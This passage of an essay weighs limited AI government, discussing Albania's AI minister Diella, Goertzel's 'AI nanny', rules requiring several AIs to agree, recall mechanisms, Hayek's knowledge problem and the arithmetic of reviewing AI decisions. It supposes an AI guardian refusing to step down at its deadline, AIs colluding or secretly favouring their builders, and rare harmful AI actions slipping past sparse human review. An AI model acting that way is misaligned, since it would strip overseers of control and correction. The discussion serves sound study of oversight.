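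Public comment would remain useful as a source of facts. A resident who knows which drain blocks every winter can tell the AI something new, even if the AI is cleverer. But comments would do less to restrain the AI, because it could reply in full to all 50,000 comments on a draft rule without changing the rule.

A legal mandate also settles only what the AI may decide, and leaves open the values it applies. At present, AI companies mostly choose those values. Anthropic, for example, trains its models on a written set of principles, a method it calls Constitutional AI. Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, argues that a private company cannot give such a document political authority, however good the principles are. He would have citizens draft it through public hearings and assemblies, and would require developers to use it in training every leading model that operates in the country.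 He calls this a thought experiment and assumes that the training works as its inventors say. His proposal would let people argue about an AI's values in public, but a court could not use it to find out why the AI had turned down a particular family's planning application.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI named Diella as a government minister. Diella had started that January as a chatbot that helped people use the government's website. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports his promise that it would make public tenders "100% incorruptible". Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) quotes a later interview in which he said that technology has no friends, accepts no coffees and fears no reprisals, while Albania is a country of cousins. His reasoning is close to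 Plato's thought that absolute power would suit a being without the usual human weaknesses.

Diella, however, has no legal powers. DW reported that the official list of 16 cabinet members did not include it and that a presidential decree made Rama responsible for its "establishment and functioning". On 8 October 2026, the Constitutional Court rejected a challenge to the arrangement by 39 opposition members of parliament, and it published its reasons a month later. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), the judges held that the decrees concerned one person's duties and laid down no general rule, so the court could not review them in this way. They also found that the members had no standing to bring a dispute over constitutional powers.

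The court described Diella as a platform without legal personality that cannot act independently. It held that using AI cannot create, extend, transfer or replace the powers that the law gives to officials, and that whoever holds a power remains responsible for what they do with it through an AI. It also wanted authorities to be able to suspend a system if someone might have tampered with its data. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026) reports that they argued that a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility, and that presenting Diella as one was more than a question of image.

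The dissenters' worry is understandable. The Albanian Government's website calls Diella the Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence, and Rama showed parliament a video in which the avatar said, "I may not be human, but I am constitutional." Its actual work is more modest. In February, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu 2026) described it as still a chatbot, and an IT expert told Shehu that there was no public evidence of it making decisions on its own. *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports a later video message in which the avatar claimed 20,000 interactions a day with citizens and said its new task was to help transform public procurement.

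The people behind Diella have caused more trouble than the software. In December 2025 a special court ordered measures including house arrest against senior officials of the agency that runs Diella. Prosecutors accuse them of rigging tenders in favour of a criminal group and taking kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice the avatar uses, is also suing for €1 million in damages. She says she agreed only to a year as the website's assistant. A court refused to suspend Diella immediately but let her case go ahead.

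The accusations against the officials remain unproven, but they expose a weakness in Rama's reasoning. Even if an AI has no cousins to favor, the officials who maintain it and choose its data do. Any law that gives real power to an AI would have to restrain its operators at least as tightly as it restrains the AI.

Diella is a poor test of limited delegation because nobody has delegated anything to it. The court could easily keep responsibility with a human official because the AI decided nothing. If an AI chose the winners of 5,000 tenders a year, the prime minister might still be answerable for every one, even though he had not made the decisions or had time to read them.

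### Power for a limited time

Mill accepted temporary dictatorship in an emergency only if the dictator used the whole of his power to remove the obstacles to the nation's freedom. The Roman republic limited its dictators to six months, and for centuries they stepped down. But they had to live among their fellow citizens afterwards, and they depended on soldiers who might refuse to follow them. The custom failed when commanders such as Julius Caesar had armies loyal to them personally.

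The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a temporary guardian in a 2012 paper on whether humanity should build a global "AI nanny". The nanny would mainly hold back more dangerous technology, including more powerful AI, until people understood it better. It would be somewhat more intelligent than humans, have access to worldwide surveillance, and control a large force of robots. Its designers would give it strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly increasing its own intelligence, or doing things that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about them. It would also have to give up control of the world within 200 years.

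But Goertzel wanted the nanny to hand control to a more intelligent AI, so people would not get it back. That fails Mill's condition, though a designer could easily change the recipient. The length of the term is a harder problem, because two hundred years is about eight generations. When the nanny stepped down, nobody alive would have governed a country or had a grandparent who did.

The deadline would also depend on the nanny's willingness to keep it. Suppose that in year 199 it believed people would destroy themselves within a decade of its departure. The more it cared about them, the stronger its reason to stay would be. Human governments renew emergency powers on similar grounds. A short term and a narrow task make an extension less likely. It would be much easier to end an AI's authority over network defence after a six-month cyberwar than its authority over everything after two centuries.

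### Several AIs that must agree

Another way to limit an AI is to make it share power. Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog, worries that a company or government might build an AI that secretly favours its builder's interests. He suggests that states could hand decisions to several AIs, for example one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which would all have to agree on a plan. Independent human and AI investigators would check that the AIs were not colluding. He also considers having an international project build the AIs that will hold power, or tightly restricting who may build them, as governments do with nuclear bombs.

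Requiring all the AIs to agree on a plan could be a strong protection. Suppose each of three AIs would wrongly approve one harmful plan in ten. If their errors were unrelated, all three would approve only one harmful plan in a thousand. If they had similar training and made the same mistakes, the figure could be close to one in ten. The rule would also block some good plans. If each AI wrongly rejected one good plan in ten, again for unrelated reasons, only about 73% of good plans would get through.

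Requiring the AIs to agree favours whatever is already in place. That is reassuring if the proposal is to rewrite the constitution, but less so if the current budget is about to expire. A law would have to specify what happens when the AIs disagree. It could send those cases to a human assembly, which would spend its limited time on proposals that at least one very capable AI doubted.

Adelstein's proposal is also in tension with his complaint about human vetoes. If three AIs must agree, the least able of them can block the other two. He could answer that three leading AIs would be far closer in ability to one another than to us, and that guarding against a company's secret loyalties is worth losing a few good plans. But once he accepts that a weaker judge can be a worthwhile safeguard, he needs another reason to rule out human judges. The obvious candidate is the size of the gap in ability,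 which would vary greatly from one kind of decision to another.

### Taking decisions back

If a handover comes early, Adelstein wants it to be reversible through a legal process similar to a constitutional convention. He does not think AI rule is uniquely hard to undo, since people have also locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. He sees no obvious reason why it is riskier for AI to hold power that might pass to humans than for humans to hold power that might pass to AI. One reason it could be riskier is that the AI giving up power would be much stronger than the humans asking for it.

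A constitutional convention may be the wrong model for recalling an AI. The US Constitution lets two-thirds of the states demand a convention to amend it, but they have never done so since it took effect in 1789. High thresholds are meant to protect a constitution from passing moods, but in a recall they would protect the AI's authority. If a recall required a two-thirds vote, the AI would stay in power even if 60% of voters wanted to remove it.

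Expiry dates, which MacAskill recommends for new laws and institutions, would reverse this. If the AI's authority lapsed every five years unless a majority renewed it, the same 60% could end it by voting no. But a temporary scandal could also end an arrangement that had worked well for decades. The law would also need to name who takes over, since a vote to remove an AI from the tax system achieves little if there is no tax office to replace it. It would also have to bar the AI from organising or counting the vote.

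The AIs might also return power without a recall. A contributor to an online forum on AI safety argued in August 2026 that people would probably hand over decisions because some danger, such as a rogue AI, left them no time. The contributor expected AIs that shared human values to find the speed of events as frightening as people did, and thought they might be better than people at negotiating a slowdown, perhaps within weeks. The AIs would then have good reason to avoid large, irreversible projects, such as settling space, until they had learned what people wanted, partly by interviewing them. After dealing with the danger, they might hand decisions back. The contributor concluded that people should not dismantle their own institutions in the meantime.

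One reader replied that this would not be enough, because a ministry can stay open while its staff forget how to run a country. Reviewing an AI's proposals gives people practice in judging someone else's solution, but not in coming up with the options, choosing under pressure or carrying out the choice. Their reviews might sound competent for years after they had lost those abilities, and the better the AIs performed, the more a capable human staff would look like a waste of money.

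This serious objection also applies to expiry dates and recall votes, because people who can no longer govern will hesitate to vote an AI out. The best remedy is probably regular practice. Every few years, civil servants could prepare a complete national budget without AI, and a few towns at a time could run their own services without it. Most of this work would be worse than the AI's, and some of it would never be used. But countries already pay for armies that spend most of their time training for wars they hope never to fight, and practice at governing can be justified in the same way.

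### What the limits cost and who enforces them

Supporters of AI rule object that these limits waste the AI's competence and speed. Adelstein also doubts that people could stay in charge for long. He thinks AIs will be so much more capable than people that competition will favour whoever hands more control to them, and that holding out would take extraordinary coordination.

The objection about waste is strongest for fast decisions, and limited delegation can largely accommodate it. A law could let an AI block cyberattacks within seconds and have people review its actions the following week. A limit does much more harm if it keeps the AI from preventing a disaster that people refuse to believe in, since a later review would not undo the damage.

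Competition is a harder problem because it could weaken the limits legally. A parliament might start by giving an AI authority over flood defences, see it do well, and add power stations, then hospitals, then taxes, especially if a neighbouring country had already done so and was growing faster. Each law might be sensible, but after thirty of them the country would have AI rule without any parliament having voted for it. Expiry dates would make legislators review each grant of power, but they might renew all thirty for the same reasons they passed them.

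Those who fear AI raise the opposite objection, that limits may not hold when the weaker party enforces them. A court has no army, and an agency obeys its rulings because the treasury can cut off the agency's money, its employees can refuse illegal orders, and the police can arrest its director. If AI runs the payments, does the employees' jobs and directs the police, enforcing a ruling against the AI depends on the AI itself.

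Legal limits could be useful even if an aligned AI would not need them and a hostile one would ignore them, because an AI might instead resemble the honest candidate in Kokotajlo's nonprofit example, whose values differ from the board's. An AI like that would respect a limited mandate, and people would have good reason to give it one. They would also have good reason to keep it from running the police, the courts' computers and the power supply to its own data centres, in case they had misjudged its character. That would make the other limits easier to enforce, unless the AI could take control of those things anyway.

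## Whether one ruler can know enough

Legal limits waste an AI's ability only if the AI knows enough to use that ability well. Mill thought a good despot would have to be all-seeing, and economists have argued for a century about whether a government could know enough to plan a whole economy. An AI ruler would have to collect the facts, work out the best plan from them, and find out what people want. Greater intelligence helps a great deal with working out a plan, less with collecting facts, and little with finding out what people want if they have reasons to hide it.

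The economists' debate began in 1920, when Ludwig von Mises argued that socialism could not allocate resources sensibly because it would abolish the market in machines, land and other means of production. Without market prices for these, a planner could not tell whether a new railway was worth the steel. The Polish economist Oskar Lange answered in the 1930s that a planning board could set prices itself, raising them for goods that ran short and lowering them for goods that piled up. He later called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age" and thought an electronic computer could do the same work in less than a second.

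### Working out the best plan

Suppose a town has 100 metres of cloth and 100 hours of labour. A coat takes 2 metres and 3 hours, and a blanket takes 4 metres and 1 hour. The planners decide that a coat is worth 3 points and a blanket 2. They want to choose the numbers of coats, c, and blankets, b, that make 3c + 2b as large as possible while keeping both 2c + 4b (the cloth used) and 3c + b (the labour used) at or below 100.

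The best plan is 30 coats and 10 blankets, worth 110 points. Making only coats would give 33, worth 99 points, and making only blankets would give 25, worth 50. The problem is a linear programme, meaning that each extra coat uses the same amount of cloth and labour and adds the same number of points. The solution also shows how scarce each resource is. Another hour of labour would add 0.8 points and another metre of cloth only 0.3, if we allow fractions of a coat. Economists call these figures shadow prices, and the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich hoped to use them to run an economy.

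The calculation depends on the points the planners assign. If they gave a blanket 3 points and a coat 1, the best plan with the same cloth and workers would be 25 blankets and no coats.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, estimated how long this calculation would take for the Soviet economy, which had about 12 million distinct products in 1983. Good commercial software could solve a problem with that many unknowns in a few minutes on a desktop computer, which he generously rounded down to one second. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan has to treat the same product in different places as different goods. With 1,000 places, there are 12 billion unknowns. Under the best guarantee he knew of, the time grows roughly as the number of unknowns to the power of 3.5, so a problem 1,000 times as large would take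 about 30 billion times as long, or roughly 1,000 years for one plan.

Shalizi considered several ways to make the planning problem easier. Accepting a less exact answer saves very little time, and calculating only the best prices is as hard as calculating the whole plan. Fixed costs make the problem harder. For example, a flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk costs nearly as much half empty as full, and no general method solves problems with such costs quickly. If the planners split the economy into parts and had a separate computer plan each one mostly independently, each computer would behave much like a firm, and the mismatches between their plans would resemble the disorder of a market.

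He thought planning was possible in principle. In a follow-up, *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, he called the difficulties a matter of scale and said this kind of planning works when the problem is small enough, the data are good and the goal is clear.

His thousand years should not worry a supporter of AI rule much. The figure comes from a guarantee about the worst case, and real problems are often easier. The simplex method, which George Dantzig invented for the US Air Force in the 1940s, has no such reassuring guarantee in its traditional form, yet Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way to Optimize* (2025) quotes a specialist who says nobody has ever seen it run slowly. One production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Faster machines and the strongly polynomial algorithm that OpenAI released on 24 November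 2026, which Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, lists among the recent advances in linear programming, ease the problem of computing a plan without supplying the facts. ("Strongly polynomial" means that the number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on how many digits the data have. Under the earlier guarantees it could, as Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, explains.)

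### Hayek's argument about knowledge

Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian economist, thought Lange had misunderstood the problem. In his 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society", he argued that planners assume they already have the data and that the hard part is getting it. Gogoll (2026), in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

1. No single mind ever has all the facts needed to allocate resources well. Many people each have a few of them, and their accounts are incomplete and often contradict one another.
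2. Many of these facts concern particular times and places, and people often can't put what they know into words.
3. Circumstances keep changing, so a planner who gathered everything would still react too late.
4. Prices allow people who know little about the wider economy to make decisions that fit together.
5. Prices can do this only where people own property and compete.

Hayek concluded that decisions should be left to the people who have the knowledge. He used tin as an example of how prices help. If a tin mine closes, or someone finds a profitable new use for tin, the price goes up. Manufacturers all over the world then use less of it, though hardly any of them know what happened. No official has to find out which of them can most easily switch to another metal.

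Hayek later argued that some knowledge doesn't exist until people act. Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* illustrates this with the Sony Walkman. Sony's co-founder, Akio Morita, launched it in 1979 despite objections from the rest of the company, after surveys had suggested that nobody wanted a tape player that couldn't record. People came to want a Walkman partly because they could buy one, so a planner who had recorded every consumer's wishes in 1978 would not have found that demand.

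In July 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines cited Hayek and argued that more intelligence would not make central planning work, because the knowledge planners need is local, short-lived and held by the people doing the work. DBx (2026), who quoted the passage on an economics blog, added that AI can no more replace markets than an abacus can. That claim is too strong. Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, says that neither Mises nor Hayek conclusively showed that planning is impossible in principle. Hayek had good reason to think that no office full of people could gather and use so many short-lived facts, but that limit depends on the planner's abilities, and AI, unlike an abacus, can process large amounts of text.

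An AI ruler could also set taxes and pass laws while leaving the price of tin to the market, as most governments do. But governments make many decisions for which there are no useful prices, such as where to put a clinic or when to close a school. Gogoll points out a similar gap inside software companies. A programmer may know that a system keeps data for 72 hours after a user deletes it, and a manager may know which users this could endanger, but no price signal brings these facts together. Human governments have the same problem, and a cabinet of twenty people is much less likely to notice such connections than an AI that reads every file. Hayek's argument is therefore a reason to be wary of central decisions by any ruler, and it doesn't favor human rulers over an AI.

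### A response for every disturbance

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics (the study of control in machines, animals and organisations), described a more general limit in the 1950s. According to his law of requisite variety, a regulator needs at least as many distinct responses as there are disturbances that call for different ones. A doctor with five drugs can't properly treat twenty diseases that each need a different drug, however clever she is. Even with all twenty drugs, she would need to be able to tell the diseases apart.

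A ruler can satisfy Ashby's law by having more responses or by making the country less varied. A ministry that sets one curriculum for 10,000 schools treats them alike, and it may then press them to become alike so that the curriculum fits. This is close to Plato's complaint that law gives everyone the same order. An AI with thousands of copies could write a different curriculum for each school, so Ashby's law is a much weaker objection to an AI than to a king. But somebody would still have to give the AI accurate information about every school.

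Chile tried to deal with the shortage of attention at the top by telling ministers only about problems that factories hadn't fixed themselves. From 1971, Salvador Allende's socialist government worked on a system called Project Cybersyn with the British management consultant Stafford Beer, who relied heavily on Ashby's ideas. State-run factories sent figures by telex to Santiago, where a computer checked whether they were within the normal range. If a figure was unusual, the factory's managers had a chance to deal with it first, and higher officials heard about it only if the trouble continued.

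The coup of 1973 ended the project before anyone could tell how well it would work. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) describes it as important for combining widely distributed data collection with human decisions, not as proof that computers could run a national economy. The system could flag only what somebody had chosen to measure, so a shoe factory that met its target with shoes that fell apart within a month would have looked normal.

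An AI could read every figure from every factory, along with many customer complaints, so it would not need the filter. But the filter also protected the factories' independence. Officials in Santiago left managers alone partly because they had no time to supervise them more closely, and an AI ruler would not have that limit.

### When local knowledge can travel

Acemoglu (2023) suggested that even if Hayek was right about decentralisation, AI may have changed the situation. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) presents the most careful version of this idea. It argues that AI weakens the case for local decisions by turning what local people know into data that others can copy, and by allowing the centre to process far more of that data.

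Their model is about a company with a headquarters and two local managers, such as a chain with two cafés. A manager can put effort into learning what the neighbourhood likes, but no contract can specify this effort in advance. If she owns the café, she will try harder, because she would still have a business if she fell out with headquarters. But headquarters has more reason to invest, and can coordinate better, if it owns both cafés. They ask which arrangement produces more value overall.

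The answer depends on two numbers. The coordination multiplier, λ, measures how much more a manager's effort is worth when headquarters runs the cafés together. The autonomy parameter, α, is between 0 and 1 and measures how much of the value of her effort a manager could achieve without headquarters. Central ownership is certain to be better if

λ > 1 + 3α.

For instance, if managers can achieve a fifth of the value alone, central ownership is better whenever coordination makes their effort more than 1.6 times as valuable. It may still be better below that figure.

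Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add Hayek's point about local knowledge. Suppose a café is useless without knowledge of local tastes, and only its manager can have this knowledge. If headquarters owns the ovens, it gains nothing, because it can't use them without her, and she loses her reason to work hard. So local ownership is always better. But if AI can learn local tastes from sales records and cameras, headquarters can own the knowledge too, and the first condition applies again.

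They treat the limits of attention in a similar way. If there are N cafés and headquarters can keep track of only K of them, central ownership is certain to be better when

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 cafés, α at 0.2 and enough attention for 10 of them, coordination would have to make effort about 12 times as valuable. If AI lets headquarters keep track of all 100, the figure falls to about 1.2. That removes most of Mill's difficulty that a despot has too few hours in the day to supervise everything.

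The history of retailing fits the model quite well. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores by satellite in 1987, and central managers came to decide what each store stocked. The share of American retail sales going to the four largest firms has risen from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%.

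But these firms plan inside a market. Walmart can look up what lorries and land cost and measure its success in dollars, and customers who dislike its plans can shop elsewhere. A government that planned everything would lose those market prices, and people can't easily leave a country. Retailing is therefore good evidence that one centre can run thousands of shops, but much weaker evidence that it could run a whole economy.

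Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect some decisions to remain local. People still read some situations better in person, rare cases provide little data to learn from, and signals take time to travel, which matters in a drone battle or on Mars. Laws may also require a human judge or pilot. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think the purely technical exceptions will shrink as AI improves, though not necessarily at a steady pace.

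### Whether the knowledge would flow to the centre

Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that knowledge can also move outward from the centre. A café chain keeps much of its knowledge about marketing and supply at headquarters, and its local managers follow a manual. With a good enough AI, the owner of a single restaurant could forecast demand and manage stock as well as a chain does, and would have less need to join one. Goldfarb also expects AI to spread widely, as computers and mobile phones did. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig allow for knowledge moving outward in their model, but still expect centralisation to prevail where coordination matters a lot.

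His reply is a useful correction, because AI could make town governments more capable as well as the central one. A town council with its own AI might run a bus service that now needs a national ministry. But Goldfarb assumes that AI remains a tool under human control and that many people have it. If one AI system governed and kept much better models for itself than it gave to citizens, it would have most of the advantages.

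The Cosmos Institute, which teaches philosophy to people who build AI, doubts that the most important knowledge can be passed on at all. Its essay describes a bank manager who senses that something is wrong while a business owner asks for more time to repay a loan, but who could not list the cues she is responding to. A transcript would leave out the handshake and the pauses, and whoever designs the recording has to decide in advance what to capture. The manager also lives in the town and will suffer if her judgment is wrong.

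This argument proves less than the essay claims. The essay concedes that people once said the same about driving, which computers have since learned, but replies that reading human intentions is different in kind. But an AI could hold the meeting itself and remember a million others like it. It doesn't have to learn exactly what the bank manager knows if it can judge loans as well as she does. The point about recording is stronger, because a fact that nobody thought to collect will be missing from every copy of the AI.

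The Walkman example is harder to answer. An AI could also invent products and test them on the public. But Morita was one of thousands of people making bets in 1979, and he could go ahead even if most of the others thought he was wrong. If a single AI approved every venture, a blind spot in its judgment would rule out the same ideas everywhere. It would be wise to fund some ventures it expected to fail, but it would then be relying on other people's judgment instead of its own.

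One reader thought the Cosmos Institute's essay set too high a standard. Perfect central planning may be impossible, the reader wrote, but the central planning we already have could be made ten times better. That seems right for much of what governments do. A ministry that now learns about a blocked drain after the flood could learn about it the morning it gets blocked. There would be less dispersed knowledge (local, short-lived facts that nobody has collected in one place), and much of what remained would be things that people had not yet discovered or did not want to tell.

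### A planner that beat a market

The simulation by Fernández Salguero compared a planner with a market. Each simulated world had 150 industries, ten regions and 140 firms. The planner observed people's needs with some error, calculated how much each industry should produce, and gave priority to essential goods. In the market, firms adjusted their output and prices over ten rounds. A second version of the market had more protection against shortages and sharp price swings. A scoring program then combined eleven kinds of harm, including unmet needs, inequality, corruption and pollution, into a single loss, where lower was better.

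On five holdout worlds, separate from the ten training worlds, the planner's mean loss was 0.11, compared with 0.27 for the improved market and 0.31 for the ordinary market. The planner also won in each of 100 other worlds.

Fernández Salguero gives several reasons not to treat this as evidence that planning works better in reality:

- The planner knew exactly which industries supplied which others, and how much each could produce. The firms could not use this information, though they also did not have to buy their supplies from one another.
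- In a typical world, 61 of the 150 industries had no firm at all, because the program assigned firms at random and no new ones could enter. The planner could order production in every industry.
- The planner had a rule for protecting essential goods, which the scoring rewarded. The market had no such rule.
- The program fixed the planner's violations of people's rights at zero.
- Four of the five types of holdout world had also appeared in training.

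The planner's estimates of demand were off by only about 3%, so it started with nearly all the knowledge that Hayek said a planner could not have. In the market it competed against, nobody could open a business to fill a gap. The result confirms that a planner with excellent information can beat a severely restricted market, but few people would have denied that. The author presents the work mainly as a framework for fairer tests, and publishing such a thorough list of its faults makes those tests easier to design.

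### Finding out what people want

An AI that knew everything about factories and drains would still not know what value to assign to a coat. Shalizi noticed that a planner needs such a value for every good in every place, and that nobody has preferences that detailed. Citizens could vote on a summary of the plan, but whoever filled in the details would also be making value judgments. He doesn't think markets solve this fairly, because people's wants count only as far as they can pay, so a rich person's whim can outweigh a poor person's need.

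A ruler can ask people for information, but they have a reason to distort their answers if those answers affect what they get. A factory manager who will receive a harder target next year has good reason to understate what the factory can produce, and a hospital funded according to need has good reason to exaggerate its need. Shalizi calls such lying a more serious problem than ordinary errors in the data, and says there is no good mathematical way of dealing with it.

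Voting has the same weakness. Suppose nine villagers are choosing between a school, a clinic and a road, and a tie goes to the school because it is cheapest. Four want the school, four want the clinic, and one wants the road but would take the clinic over the school. If everyone votes honestly, the school wins the tie. If the person who wants the road claims to want the clinic, the clinic wins five to four, so she does better by lying.

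A better voting rule can't remove this problem entirely. In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about rules that pick a single winner from people's rankings without using chance. If at least three options can win and people may rank them in any order, then either one person's favourite always wins, or someone will sometimes do better by misreporting. The theorem covers every rule of this kind, so even a superintelligent AI could not design an exception. An AI could remove the incentive to lie by ignoring everyone's wishes, but then it would no longer be trying to do what people want.

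The theorem shows only that lying sometimes helps the liar, and one voter among millions will seldom know when it would. The theorem also has useful exceptions. Suppose three people want tax rates of 10%, 20% and 60%, and each prefers rates closer to their own. If the government takes the average, which is 30%, the third person can push it up to about 43% by claiming to want 100%. If the government takes the middle answer, the rate is 20% whether the third person says 60% or 100%. Economists have also designed payment schemes that make honesty each person's best strategy by charging people for the effect of their answer on everyone else, but these work well only if money matters about equally to everybody.

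Elections have the same problem, so it doesn't by itself favour human government. But it does undermine the idea that an AI could simply collect everyone's wishes and add them up. Industries and well-organised groups would learn how the AI responded to what they said, probably with help from AIs of their own.

An AI could check what people tell it. Fernández Salguero tested a rule that compared reports of need with an independent signal and punished large gaps. It caught about 91% of the exaggerations, and lying left people worse off on average. But the rule relied on the signal being accurate, and someone has to obtain that signal. A government can get one by inspecting a hospital's beds, but it can't inspect how much a family would mind losing the view from its kitchen.

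### Watching in place of asking

The AI could watch what people do instead of asking them what they want. Their purchases, journeys, messages and medical records might reveal a good deal about what they want, including things they would be embarrassed to say. Companies already use data like this to predict what customers will buy. But the more a ruler relies on such data, the more closely it has to watch people's private lives.

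Watching people also doesn't fully solve the problem of misreporting. Once people know that their behaviour affects their taxes or their place in a queue, they can use it to mislead, as they could with a false report. Someone who wants a bus route might take pointless trips to make demand look higher. The AI could guard against this by keeping its methods secret, but then citizens couldn't challenge its reasons. It could also watch so much that nobody could keep up the pretence, but then citizens would have nowhere to think or complain unobserved.

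A scoring system can easily leave out the harm of surveillance. Fernández Salguero suggests counting the intensity of surveillance among a planner's violations of rights, and says rights may belong among the constraints on a plan rather than the things it can trade away. Otherwise a large enough gain in output would justify any amount of spying. An aligned AI might never misuse what it learned, but people who believed it was always watching might still avoid going to a meeting or seeing a doctor. They would also have to trust every later version of the AI with the same files.

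Surveillance would also show what people want now, which may not be what they would choose after talking to one another. Many participants changed their views during the Habermas Machine experiments. Surveillance could not have found their settled opinion on asylum beforehand because, like demand for the Walkman, it did not exist yet. An AI might predict the outcome of such discussions, but if it acted on its prediction without the discussion, nobody could find out whether it was right, and people would lose the chance to persuade each other.

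### A wise ruler that governs little

A superintelligent AI would understand this at least as well as Hayek did, so its supporters can reply that it would leave most decisions to others. It would keep markets, let towns run their own schools, and not spy on anyone. It would decide only the few matters that need a view of the whole country, such as the response to a pandemic.

This is a good answer to the charge that an AI ruler would repeat the mistakes of Soviet planners. A ruler that knows the limits of its knowledge is better than one that doesn't, and many human rulers have not known theirs. Even Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, who expect more centralisation, think an economy run entirely by AIs might decentralise some of its decisions.

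But they mean decisions spread among AIs. Hayek argued that decisions should be made by whoever has the local knowledge, and his argument doesn't depend on that being a person. An AI ruler could put a copy of itself in every town hall and let each copy decide for its own town. That might solve much of the knowledge problem while leaving the residents with no more say than before.

An AI that held back only because it knew too little would also have less reason to hold back as it learned more. Suppose it lets towns set their own bus routes because the residents know which routes they need. Five years later, it may predict their needs better than they do, and that reason would be gone. It would then need a reason for leaving the choice to them that holds even when they know less, such as the value of practice in self-government or of not living at a master's mercy.

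Governing little would also give up some of what made AI rule attractive. Bentham's Bulldog wants AIs in charge partly because people ignore moral arguments they find inconvenient, such as those about animals. An AI that left food to shoppers and farming to farmers would not correct that error. If it intervened, it would be overruling people on a question that doesn't depend on their local knowledge.

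Finally, the AI would still decide which decisions to leave to others, and could take them back. Choosing how much power towns, courts and markets should have is among the most important decisions a government makes. To choose well, the AI would need to know a great deal about who could be trusted with what, though far less than it would need to run everything itself. An AI adviser could use the same knowledge to tell a parliament that the national ministry should stop choosing bus routes. Parliament could then give that choice to the towns without giving the AI any power to take it back.

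## How much people can check

An AI that knew everything worth knowing about a country could still make bad decisions, and somebody would have to notice them. The share of its decisions that people can check depends on how many it makes, how long each takes to examine, and how many hours people have to examine them.

### The arithmetic of checking

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes this as a simple constraint. Let V be the number of decisions that need review in a given period, L the time that one proper review takes, and C the total time that reviewers have. They can review everything properly only if

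V × L ≤ C.

Otherwise, coverage, the share of decisions that people check, is C/(VL). Naito calls the constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions. The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but the time a proper review takes is much less certain.

Suppose an AI makes a million decisions a day about benefits, permits and taxes, and the state employs 500 people to review them. If a review takes ten minutes and each reviewer spends six hours a day on reviews, each can check 36 decisions a day. Together they check 18,000, or 1.8% of the total. Checking every decision would take almost 28,000 reviewers.

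Reviewers also miss things. If they pick decisions at random and spot half of the harmful ones they see, they have a 0.9% chance of catching any particular harmful decision. The chance that they catch none is 0.991^20, or about 83%, if the AI makes 20 harmful decisions, and about 1% if it makes 500.

Random checks are therefore good at finding patterns. If 2% of the AI's decisions wrongly denied someone a benefit, the reviewers would see about 360 such cases a day and recognise about 180 of them, so they would find the problem that day. But they would probably miss a rare, serious act. A single order giving a criminal group access to the power grid would have a 99.1% chance of going undetected.

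Working faster doesn't solve this. Five-minute reviews would double coverage to 3.6%, but if reviewers then spotted only a quarter of the harmful decisions they saw, their chance of catching any given harmful decision would still be 0.9%. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

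Low coverage matters even if the AI is aligned and makes few harmful decisions, because people still need a way to learn that it is aligned. A day in which reviewers find no harmful decisions is weak evidence of that. If the AI made 100 harmful decisions a day, the reviewers in the example would find none of them on about 40% of days. A clean record over a whole month would rule out harm on that scale, but the AI might still make one terrible decision if it later had a reason to.

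Supporters of self-government can fairly reply that the most important public decisions, such as those about wars and constitutions, are few enough that people can usually find time to examine them properly. Lack of time is therefore a poor reason to let an AI make them. But large decisions depend on small ones. A parliament can debate a budget for weeks and still rely on thousands of estimates that none of its members has checked.

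### Why checking falls behind

If the amount of work to review grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers gains only about 2.6 years (ln 2/ln 1.3) before the work exceeds their capacity. Even permanently cutting the work by 95% gains only 11.4 years. Naito therefore wants institutions to limit the growth itself, for example by capping how much each person may submit.

Naito is thinking of patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where anyone can submit as much as they like. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. A state could similarly cap the number of decisions its AI may make each day. People could then still review the decisions, but the state would lose some of the speed it wanted from the AI.

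Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, explain the problem in terms of cost. In their model, the cost of automating a task is

c_A = H / (K × (A + P)),

where H measures how complex the task is, K is computing power, and A and P are public and privately owned knowledge. The cost of having a person verify the result is

c_H = w × t / S,

where t is the time it takes for the truth about the result to come out, S is the checker's experience, and w is the checker's wage. Extra computing power lowers the first cost and leaves the second where it was. If computing power doubled every year and nothing else changed, a task that costs €64 to automate today would cost €1 in six years, while verifying it would cost as much as it does now.

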